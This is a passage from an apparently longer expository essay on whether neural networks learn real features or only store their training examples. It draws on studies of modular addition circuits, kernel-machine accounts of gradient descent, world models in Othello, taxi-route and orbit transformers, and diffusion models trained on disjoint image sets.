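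A network can compensate by using more circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the Clock network got 100%. On single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's outputs, and the Clock formula accounted for 75%.

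Many networks did not clearly use circles. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the main patterns in a network's representation of the numbers were almost perfect waves. Among one-layer transformers that got every held-out sum right, 34% passed, compared with 6% to 12% of the transformers with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not settle how those networks add. Perfect accuracy on held-out sums is therefore poor evidence that any particular network uses a circle.

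Some researchers doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks and examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both designs, the first layer of neurons responded to the sum of the two positions, as in the Pizza, even in the network that was supposed to be a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two as versions of one method, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the frequencies together leave only one.

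If they are right, the account of how these networks combine two positions needs correcting, but the claim that the networks use circles still holds. Their theorem assumes that each neuron responds to a single frequency, so it does not explain the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no clear circles.

### Addition in language models

Larger models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where numbers are written in digits and have many uses besides arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three language models adding numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, the representation of a number resembled a helix, which combined a line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle that repeats every 10, so that circle keeps track of the last digit.

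Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J, one of the three models, a sum with the wrong first number and then replacing its internal activity for that number. Inserting the full activity for the right number shifted the model towards the right answer. Inserting only the part a nine-term helix could describe had 86% as much effect, compared with 37% for a polynomial of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. They conclude that the models add by a version of the Clock. The helix did less well when the task was to multiply by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

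*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues instead that language models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple property, such as whether the answer falls in a certain range or has certain digits. The two accounts may overlap, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could also be part of a circle that repeats every 10.

How a model reads and writes numbers can affect whether circles appear. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on models trained from scratch on addition. When a model had to write a long answer in several pieces, each piece was a sum modulo 1000, and circles emerged. When the answer was a single piece, several methods worked, and the result varied with the training algorithm. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition, so correct answers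 to such questions need not come from a clock-like circle.

A model can represent numbers well without having learned a general rule for adding them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model whose accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers after the researchers improved how it represented them internally. They note that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing the numeral and carrying out the addition. This difficulty did not arise with Nanda and colleagues' network, because its 113 symbols were the only numbers it could receive, and its held-out sums were of the same kind as its training sums.

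### Predictions as weighted sums of examples

A sceptic can accept everything Nanda and colleagues found and still deny that the network contains more than its examples. Domingos (2020) gave this objection a mathematical form in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine computes its output for a new input as a weighted sum over stored training examples, using the kernel to measure similarity. It is similar to the exemplar models that psychologists used for dot patterns.

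Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error. Each training example contributes its own push to every step. The push from example *xᵢ* also changes the output for any other input *x*, by an amount proportional to

$$K_t(x, x_i) = \nabla_w f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_t(x_i).$$

Here *f*ₜ is the network at time *t*, and ∇ lists how its output responds to a small change in each weight. Two inputs count as similar if the same changes to the weights affect both outputs in the same way. Adding up all the pushes over the whole of training gives

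$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\,K_t(x,x_i)\,dt,$$

where ℓ′ᵢ measures how the error on example *i* would change if the network's output for it rose slightly. The final prediction is the untrained network's output plus one contribution from each training example.

Domingos concluded that the weights of a trained network are in effect "a superposition of the training examples". He also doubted that deep learning discovers new representations, because he thought gradient descent only selects among features that the network's design already provides.

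A model can fit the formula and still have learned a rule, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 0, and the only training example is the input 2 with the output 6. Training raises *w* to 3, so the model gives 15 for the input 5. In the formula, the similarity of 5 to 2 is 5 × 2 = 10 and the example's total weight is 1.5, so the output is also 1.5 × 10 = 15. The same model can therefore be described as multiplying by 3 or as comparing the input with the stored example.

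Domingos's proof assumes that the model is differentiable and that the training steps are infinitely small. He extends it to training on random samples of the data, but leaves other variants of gradient descent open. He also notes that a penalty on the weights adds a term to the prediction that does not compare the new input with any training example. Nanda and colleagues' networks needed such a penalty, so even on Domingos's account their predictions are not purely weighted sums over the training examples.

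Critics have focused on the term "kernel machine". An ordinary kernel machine gives each example a fixed weight, but Domingos acknowledges that his formula takes that form only if the weights can depend on the new input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret, and *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) makes a similar criticism. Courtois and colleagues say the proof instead shows that the network's rate of change at each moment is a kernel machine. But their experiments partly support Domingos. On a difficult task with shapes, their network failed on examples too different from its training set, as he would expect of a kernel machine.

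Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, showed that training steps of realistic size depart noticeably from the smooth path in Domingos's proof, and derived an exact formula for such steps. The formula is generally a sum of many kernel machines, one for each training step, but for ordinary classification networks it reduces to a single kernel machine if the network starts with the same output for every input. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the result to several widely used training methods, for the average output and with an error that shrinks with the step size. Their assumptions exclude networks with sharp corners in their response, such as the one Nanda and colleagues analysed.

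These repairs make it reasonable to accept that a prediction can be traced, at least approximately, to the training examples. But the network's outputs trace back to the same 3,830 sums both before grokking, at 1,400 passes, and after it, at 14,000, and only the later network gets the held-out sums right. The difference is in how much each training sum counts towards a new one, which depends on the similarity measure that the network developed during training.

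### A kernel method that learns its own similarity

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a kernel machine. For sums modulo 61, its input was a list of 122 zeros and ones, with one 1 marking the first number and another marking the second. By any ordinary measure of distance, the stored sums closest to 10 + 4 are those that share a number with it in the same place, such as 10 + 5 or 9 + 4. None of these can have the same answer as 10 + 4, so a machine that copied the answer of the nearest stored sum would do worse than guessing.

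A Recursive Feature Machine repeats three steps. It fits a kernel machine to the training sums, measures how strongly the outputs respond to each part of the input and each combination of parts, and uses those measurements to transform the inputs. The transformation changes which sums count as similar in the next round. The method does not use gradient descent, and its error on the training sums is zero in every round.

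The model got almost none of the held-out sums right for about the first eight rounds, then all of them a few rounds later. Meanwhile, a striped pattern gradually formed in its table of measurements, with values repeating along diagonals that wrap round from the last number to the first, as on a clock face. Networks trained on the same task developed the same stripes. For multiplication, the stripes appeared only after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers using the renaming that turns multiplication into addition.

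Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression, so late generalisation alone is not evidence that a system has discovered a concept.

Mallinar and colleagues also applied striped transformations, made from random numbers, to the inputs before training. A standard kernel machine, which cannot learn features, then generalised better than the one that had to learn the stripes. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the sums in this form reached 100% accuracy on the rest within several hundred passes, while networks given the plain inputs had not done so after 3,000. Most of the generalisation therefore comes from the stripes, whether they are supplied or learned.

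Mallinar and colleagues proved that one kernel machine with such stripes computes exactly the Fourier method that Nanda and colleagues described. The proof covers a machine trained on every possible pair, with a separate transformation for each answer, so it does not explain success on held-out sums. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that a similar mechanism operates when the machine is trained on only some of the pairs.

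Mallinar and colleagues' machine adds correctly by computing a sum over its stored examples. The claim that learned features are irreducible to examples is therefore too strong if it means that the predictions can't be written as such a sum. But the machine stored the same examples in the first round, when it failed, so they don't explain its success without the similarity measure it learned from them. That measure contains the circular structure, which is the feature in question. Theorists study how many examples a learner would have to keep as a separate question, called sample compression.

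## Othello moves, planetary orbits and the search for a world model

The circles in the addition network describe a table of sums. People often make the bigger claim that a network that predicts more complicated data must contain a model of whatever produced the data, whether a game, a city or a solar system. This is the most ambitious version of step 4 in the argument from generalisation.

Researchers call this a world model, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a modest definition with two conditions. The relations among the network's internal states must mirror the relations among the things they represent, and the network's success must depend on this correspondence. An accurate map in a taxi meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if the driver uses it.

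### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. It starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. A player may put a disc on an empty square only if this traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. A player who can't trap anything misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. Trapped discs change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times.

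In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares where the players placed discs, and the network learned to predict the next square. The lists did not give the rules, the colours or which squares were neighbours. On new games, the move the network rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

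To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that began on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. On games from the missing quarter, the new network's top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Its training data had included no games with this opening, so the test games were outside the training distribution. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some test boards also appeared in training games. But a network could benefit from this only if it could infer from the moves that the boards were the same.

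The lists of moves don't include the board, but they imply it, because the board explains which moves occur in them and which don't. (They can't imply that the first player's discs are black, because swapping the names of the colours would change nothing.) To test whether the network had learned to represent the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified at least 25.4% when trained on the activity of an untrained network.

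These probes were themselves small neural networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that such a probe computes the board from traces of the moves, so that the board is in the probe, not the network. The comparison with the untrained network counts against this, because the untrained network's activity also contains traces of the moves. But the comparison doesn't rule it out, since training may put those traces in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

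The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity partway through a game until the probe's output showed one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The adjustment reduced these errors from 2.68 to 0.12 per case. On boards that no legal game could reach, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that had only memorised sequences of moves would have had no sequence to draw on for those boards.

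### A simpler way to read the board

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the network's activations. These probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, so they concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Earlier probes had been used to detect colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for a linear probe for black, white or empty.

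The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let *s* be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The disc is black when *s* × *t* is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of *s* and *t* always has the same sign as their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from these two numbers, even though they determine it.

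A probe's score also needs a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates that a probe could get roughly 80% of squares right using only where each player had put their discs, ignoring every change of colour. The linear black-and-white probe did worse than this, so its score isn't evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The linear mine-and-yours probe scored 92% of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

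With the simpler reading, Nanda and colleagues could change the network's predictions by adding a single list of numbers to its activity at each layer. Changing the owner of a disc in this way left 0.10 errors per case, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Because such a simple change worked, the board is less likely to have been an artefact of the probes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

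### One board, many local rules

Nanda and colleagues also found that in the second half of a game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than it had all 64 squares right, so its internal board did not fully explain its predictions. By then most squares are full and a larger share of the empty ones are legal moves, so the network may be able to use simpler clues. Changing the internal board late in the game still changed the network's predictions, which shows that it was using the board too.

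According to Millière and Buckner, later research suggests that the network works out the board using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single compact procedure. It seems to have learned many separate rules about small parts of the board, some of which conflict, and to combine their results. One rule might be that a player can move to D3 if the opponent has D4 and the player has D5. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an automatic search for neurons that follow such rules.

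This finding is about how the network computes the board. The probes and interventions still show that the network has a world model and uses it, although some people take the finding to show that it has none. Writing out the official rule of Othello for every square also produces a long list of local conditions. A transformer with eight layers can't replay a 60-move game one move at a time, so it has to do much of the computation in parallel.

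The local rules do seem to leave errors. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability the network gave to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. The total rose as the game went on and reached 7.1% at move 58. A program with the exact board and the exact rules would give illegal moves no probability. Cao and colleagues could also train probes to detect from the network's activity whether a move was legal and which rule an illegal move had broken.

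### Routes through Manhattan

A network can make legal moves almost all the time while ignoring the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

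Vafa and colleagues based stricter tests on a theorem about systems with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. In such a system, any two different states allow different continuations, though the difference may appear only after many steps. In their *compression* test, two sequences lead to the same state, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In their *distinction* tests, the sequences lead to different states, and the network should correctly identify which continuations are allowed after one but not the other.

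They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, represented as a map with 4,580 intersections. Each journey gave the starting point, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random routes. Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were possible when the starting point and destination had not appeared together in training. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

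| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the network's predictions reflect. The first two networks failed all the new tests. The third failed only compression, for which Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations and counted a pair of sequences as a failure if any continuation was wrong. If errors were scattered at random, an error rate of 2.3% per continuation would lower the score to 50%. But they report that the number of samples made little difference, which suggests that the errors were concentrated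 in particular pairs.

They also drew the map implied by each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route would otherwise have been impossible. The random-route network's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. Occasional random errors therefore don't fully explain the flaws in the network's map.

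The networks differed more when they had to handle detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns with other legal turns, the shortest-route network completed 8% of journeys correctly, while the random-route network completed all of them. With 50% of turns replaced, the random-route network still completed 97%.

They found the same contrast in Othello. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on championship games, and both this network and the random-game network played legal games when no moves were replaced. With 10% of moves replaced at random, the random-game network still completed 97% of games legally, but the championship network completed only 5%. On compression, the random-game network scored 98% and the championship network 0%. The championship network had far fewer games to learn from, so the difference may be due to the amount of training data as well as the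 kind.

### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-route network and disagreed with the earlier conclusion about its map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from this activity with 99.7% accuracy. They then changed the activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection, next to its destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network output the turn that led to the destination from the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8% of tests when they used random intersections instead.

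The network also represented the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and gave the network a turn, the correct next intersection became the most active for 76.6% of streets and was among the five most active for 93.3%.

They traced the errors to how the network represents position. It encodes thousands of intersections in a limited space, so their representations overlap. On a long journey, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a different one can exceed it. The network had little training on such cases, because its training journeys typically began 9 moves from the destination, while those used to draw the implied map had a median of 32. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) makes a similar objection to the original evaluation, and limits its own tests to journeys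 that need no longer planning than the training ones.

Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the network had the right intersection after both sequences, and in the failed pairs it went wrong only later. When they kept strengthening the signal for the true intersection, the compression score rose from 52% to 69%, and success on a difficult detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

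This is good evidence that the random-route network contains an accurate map and uses it. It doesn't show the same for the other networks, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-route network. Part of the original criticism also still holds, because more than a quarter of the difficult detours failed even after the repair, and a network with an accurate map is still unreliable if it loses track of its position.

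### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with gravity, which also explains falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravity.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further on new tasks to see what it would learn most easily. They call this an inductive bias probe, but unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read the network's activity. A network that uses the quantities in Newton's laws should easily learn other tasks that depend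 on them, and should treat two situations alike when those quantities are similar.

The network did neither. In the clearest test, they trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, and then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five did not include distance at all. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When Vafa and colleagues gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

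That comparison is not quite fair, because the simpler learner had the planets' masses and the transformer did not. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the positions contain very little information about mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit. This could explain why the transformer got the size of the force wrong. It is a less convincing explanation for why the formulas left out distance, which can be worked out from the positions.

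Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. As in the modular addition experiments, nothing in the symbols showed which ones stood for neighbouring positions. The network learned this only roughly, so it could not calculate distances accurately.

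Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to make them more stable. They then varied how many past positions a transformer could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse, like Kepler. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force, like Newton. The reason is that, over a short time Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

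$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) + \mathbf{a}(t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's last step in a straight line. The last term bends the path, and it depends on the acceleration **a**, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A transformer given only two positions can't fit a whole ellipse, so it needs something equivalent to the acceleration.

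Both versions predict orbits, so we can't tell from successful predictions which one a network has learned. That depended on an inductive bias that Liu and colleagues supplied. This was a lot of help, because restricting the network to recent positions builds in a fact about Newton's laws. Their simulated planets also all orbited a sun of the same mass, which makes the force easier to learn.

### What the test score leaves open

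There is a mathematical reason why excellent predictions can leave so much undecided. The usual measure of a language model's performance is its test loss,

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x),$$

where *p*(*x*) is how often the sequence *x* occurs in the data and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives it. Sequences that never occur have a *p*(*x*) of zero and contribute nothing. Suppose that two Othello networks make identical predictions except after an opening on C5, and that both the training and the test games leave out that opening. The networks have exactly the same test loss, even if one plays perfectly after C5 and the other plays nonsense.

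Nearly the same applies to rare situations. Suppose a situation comes up once in a million predictions, and one model gives the correct next symbol a probability of 99% while another gives it 1%. The difference adds less than 0.000005 to the second model's average loss per prediction, which is too little to notice. More test data from the same source would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it wouldn't give the rare case any more weight.

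Two models can give the same outputs but respond differently to the same further training, as the two one-number models of subliminal learning did. So the orbit network's near-perfect predictions did not guarantee that it would learn about forces easily. A network's inductive bias favours some behaviours over others outside its training data, but we can't tell which from the test loss.

### Successful theories that were false

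Philosophers of science have had a very similar debate about theories. In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Inferring a world model from good predictions follows the same reasoning.

In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that had been successful but are now considered false. It included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and the theory that light is a wave in an invisible medium called the ether. The wave theory had even passed a test on a new kind of case. In 1818 Siméon Poisson calculated that Augustin Fresnel's version of it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which Poisson thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

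Defenders of Putnam's argument answered that the successful part of such a theory often survives. John Worrall pointed out that Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappeared in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism, although the elastic ether did not. On this view, the success was evidence for the mathematical structure, not the ether. Similarly, a network's accurate predictions of orbits are good evidence that it has captured their shape, but much weaker evidence that it has captured the force behind them.

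Bas van Fraassen argued instead that the success of science is no miracle, because scientists discard the theories that fail. Training selects a network's weights in much the same way. Selection explains why a trained network does well on the kind of data used to train it, but not why it does well after an opening that was never in its training set. Testing a network on the quarter of the game tree that Li and colleagues left out of training is therefore more informative than testing it on any number of ordinary held-out games.

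The comparison is limited in an important way. Physicists can read Fresnel's theory, but they can't check it against the true nature of light. Othello researchers know exactly what produced the data, but they have difficulty reading the network's "theory". They can still examine the network's internals, so they don't have to rely only on its success as evidence.

### When to credit a network with a feature

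These studies suggest three requirements for showing that a network has learned a feature. Researchers should be able to read the feature from the network's activity, changing the feature should change the output as expected, and the network should be able to use the feature for new tasks. The modular addition network met the first two. All three requirements have drawn objections.

Reading a feature with a probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares a probe to a device that identifies letters thrown into a pond from the ripples they make, even though the pond does not use that information. A probe can also miss a feature that is present because the researchers looked for it in the wrong form, as happened with the linear black-and-white probes.

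Interventions answer the objection about the pond, but they can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself. The result may then show what the network could do with a feature rather than what it normally does. This worry applies most to the impossible Othello boards, which are also the most impressive test. A related problem is that the network may have several ways to get the same answer, as it seems to late in the game.

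Even after a successful intervention, it may be unclear which feature the researchers changed. Philosophers discuss a similar problem with a frog whose brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees. If the response meant "fly or bee", the frog would never be mistaken. In Othello, the feature could represent the whole board or just enough of it to determine the legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, many of its wrong boards allowed the same next moves as the right one. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether a network's errors occur when its internal state is wrong, and whether correcting the state corrects the error. Beckmann and colleagues' repair of the taxi's position passes this test for many of the illegal turns.

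The requirement to support new tasks is the most demanding, and the Othello networks did poorly on it. Vafa and colleagues gave every board a random label, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different games that led to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. One objection is that this tests the further training as much as the network, since a few new examples may not be enough to make the network use a feature it already has. Another is that a network can group boards by their legal moves and still have an accurate model. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network represented intersections with the same legal turns similarly but still distinguished them. The grouping even helped, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make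 a legal move.

It is also unclear which new tasks should count. Kepler could not have calculated the force on a planet, but it would be odd to deny that he had a model of its orbit. Some cognitive scientists ask for much more than the tests here do, requiring that a system can use its model to try out possible futures before it acts. Millière and Buckner know of no evidence that the Othello network does this. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree and suggests that networks often have a "fractured" understanding, made of pieces that each work well over a limited range. That description fits the Othello network's local rules and the taxi network's trouble on long journeys better than a plain yes or no does.

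## Image generators trained on separate sets of pictures

Researchers could check the Othello, taxi and orbit networks against a known game, map or law. They can't do this with a network that generates pictures of faces, because nobody knows the exact rule for which arrangements of pixels look like faces. They can instead train two networks on sets with no pictures in common and see whether both make the same new pictures.

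The networks in these experiments are diffusion models, the type behind many AI image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures, in amounts ranging from light speckling to almost pure static, and the network learns to estimate the clean versions. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and gets the network's estimate of the clean picture. It moves the noisy picture a small part of the way towards this estimate, gets a new estimate from the result, and repeats these steps until no noise is left.

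### Why a perfect network could only copy

Suppose the noisy picture is *y* and the noise in each pixel has a typical size of σ. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to *y*, weighted by how probable each one is. During training, the only clean pictures are the training pictures, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, so the best possible estimate is

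$$f(y)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

This is an exemplar model, like those for dot patterns, and training pictures closer to *y* get more weight.

Suppose each picture has a single pixel and the training set has two pictures, with brightnesses of 0 and 10. If the current brightness is 6 and σ is 3, the second picture gets 75% of the weight and the estimate is 7.5. The program then moves the brightness to 7, and σ falls to 2. The second picture now gets 99% of the weight and the estimate is 9.9. Each step towards a training picture gives that picture more weight in the next estimate, so the process ends at 10.

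*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) describes the same feedback in full-sized pictures. A network that solved its training task perfectly would turn any noise into a copy of a training picture. Real diffusion models often make new pictures, so they can't have solved the task perfectly. This doesn't explain why their imperfect solutions still produce sensible pictures.

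A classifier can memorise its training set and still do well on new inputs. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that a diffusion model that has fully memorised its training set makes only copies. They distinguish novelty, which means not copying, from fidelity, which means matching the real distribution of pictures. People often call both generalisation. A model that copies its training pictures still has high fidelity, and one that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity.

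### Two networks with no shared pictures

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues used photographs of celebrities, reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. They removed near-duplicates, took two sets with no photograph in common, and trained a separate network of the same design on each. They repeated this with sets ranging from 1 to 100,000 photographs. They then gave both networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting faces.

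Their measure was cosine similarity, which treats each picture as a long list of pixel values:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The similarity score is 1 when two pictures are identical or differ only in overall brightness. Any two photographs of faces have a lot in common, so a high score means little by itself. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore also compared each generated face with the most similar photograph in the training set of the network that generated it.

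With 1 to 100 photographs, each network reproduced pictures from its own set. With 1,000, the faces still resembled particular training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks made faces that were nearly identical to each other and much less like anything in either training set.

The result also held for pictures of bedrooms and for a second, smaller network design. With that design, 20,000 bedroom pictures of 32 × 32 pixels were enough. The agreement was not perfect. In one example with 100,000 photographs, the two networks started from the same noise but diverged about halfway through and ended with different faces.

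### What the agreement rules out

A good score on held-out pictures would be weaker evidence, because two networks with the same average error can still make different pictures from the same noise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tested held-out pictures, and found that a network trained on 100,000 photographs removed noise from them as well as it did from its training pictures.

The usual comparison between training and held-out data can fail to detect copying by an image generator. Researchers often score a generator by its FID, which measures how far the overall statistics of its pictures are from those of real ones. Marion and Wu calculated FID against both the training pictures and the held-out pictures as their networks went from making new pictures to making copies. The two scores stayed almost equal throughout, because a batch of copied training pictures has much the same statistics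 as a batch of held-out ones.

Training networks on separate sets of pictures shows directly whether they copy. If each network reproduced pictures from its own set, the outputs would differ, since the sets have no picture in common. When the outputs match, they can't depend on a particular picture that only one network saw. According to *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026), when models generalise, a generated picture carries little information about which set the model was trained on.

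The two networks still had the same design, and their training sets came from the same collection, with the same kinds of faces, poses and lighting. Their agreement could reflect the population of faces that both sets were drawn from, but it could also reflect a shared error, just as two bathroom scales of the same make can both read two kilos too high. Agreement shows that the choice of examples no longer matters, but not that the result is correct. Two networks that always produced a plain grey square would also agree perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and rely on the quality of the faces as evidence that the networks had learned something accurate.

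Agreement between two networks also doesn't show that they have stopped storing examples. Hintzman's simulation of memory stored every dot pattern it was given. Two copies, each trained on a different large set of distortions of the same prototype, would produce similar outputs, because averaging the stored patterns cancels their differences.

### The preferences that both networks share

Without some built-in preference, the number of examples needed to learn a distribution of pictures grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Even 100,000 faces would therefore leave most of the distribution undetermined, and two networks could learn different distributions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the networks' agreement to a strong inductive bias, which they looked for in how the networks remove noise.

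At any given moment, their network splits the noisy picture into patterns *e*ₖ and keeps a fraction λₖ of each:

$$f(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\langle y,e_k\rangle\,e_k .$$

The term in angle brackets is the amount of pattern *k* in the noisy picture. If the network knew the strength *s*ₖ of each pattern in the clean picture, the best fraction to keep would be

$$\lambda_k=\frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2+\sigma^2}.$$

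With noise of size 1, a denoiser should keep 90% of a pattern of strength 3 but only 20% of a pattern of strength 0.5. This works best when a few strong patterns make up most of the picture. The networks used wave patterns that ran along the outlines of objects and across smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

To test whether the networks were biased towards such waves or had learned them from faces, the researchers trained networks on artificial pictures. In one set, every picture was a disc that varied in only five ways: its two coordinates, its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best method keeps five patterns. The network kept those five but also some unnecessary waves, so it removed less noise than it could have. Because the bias appeared even where it made the results worse, it is unlikely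 to have come from the data.

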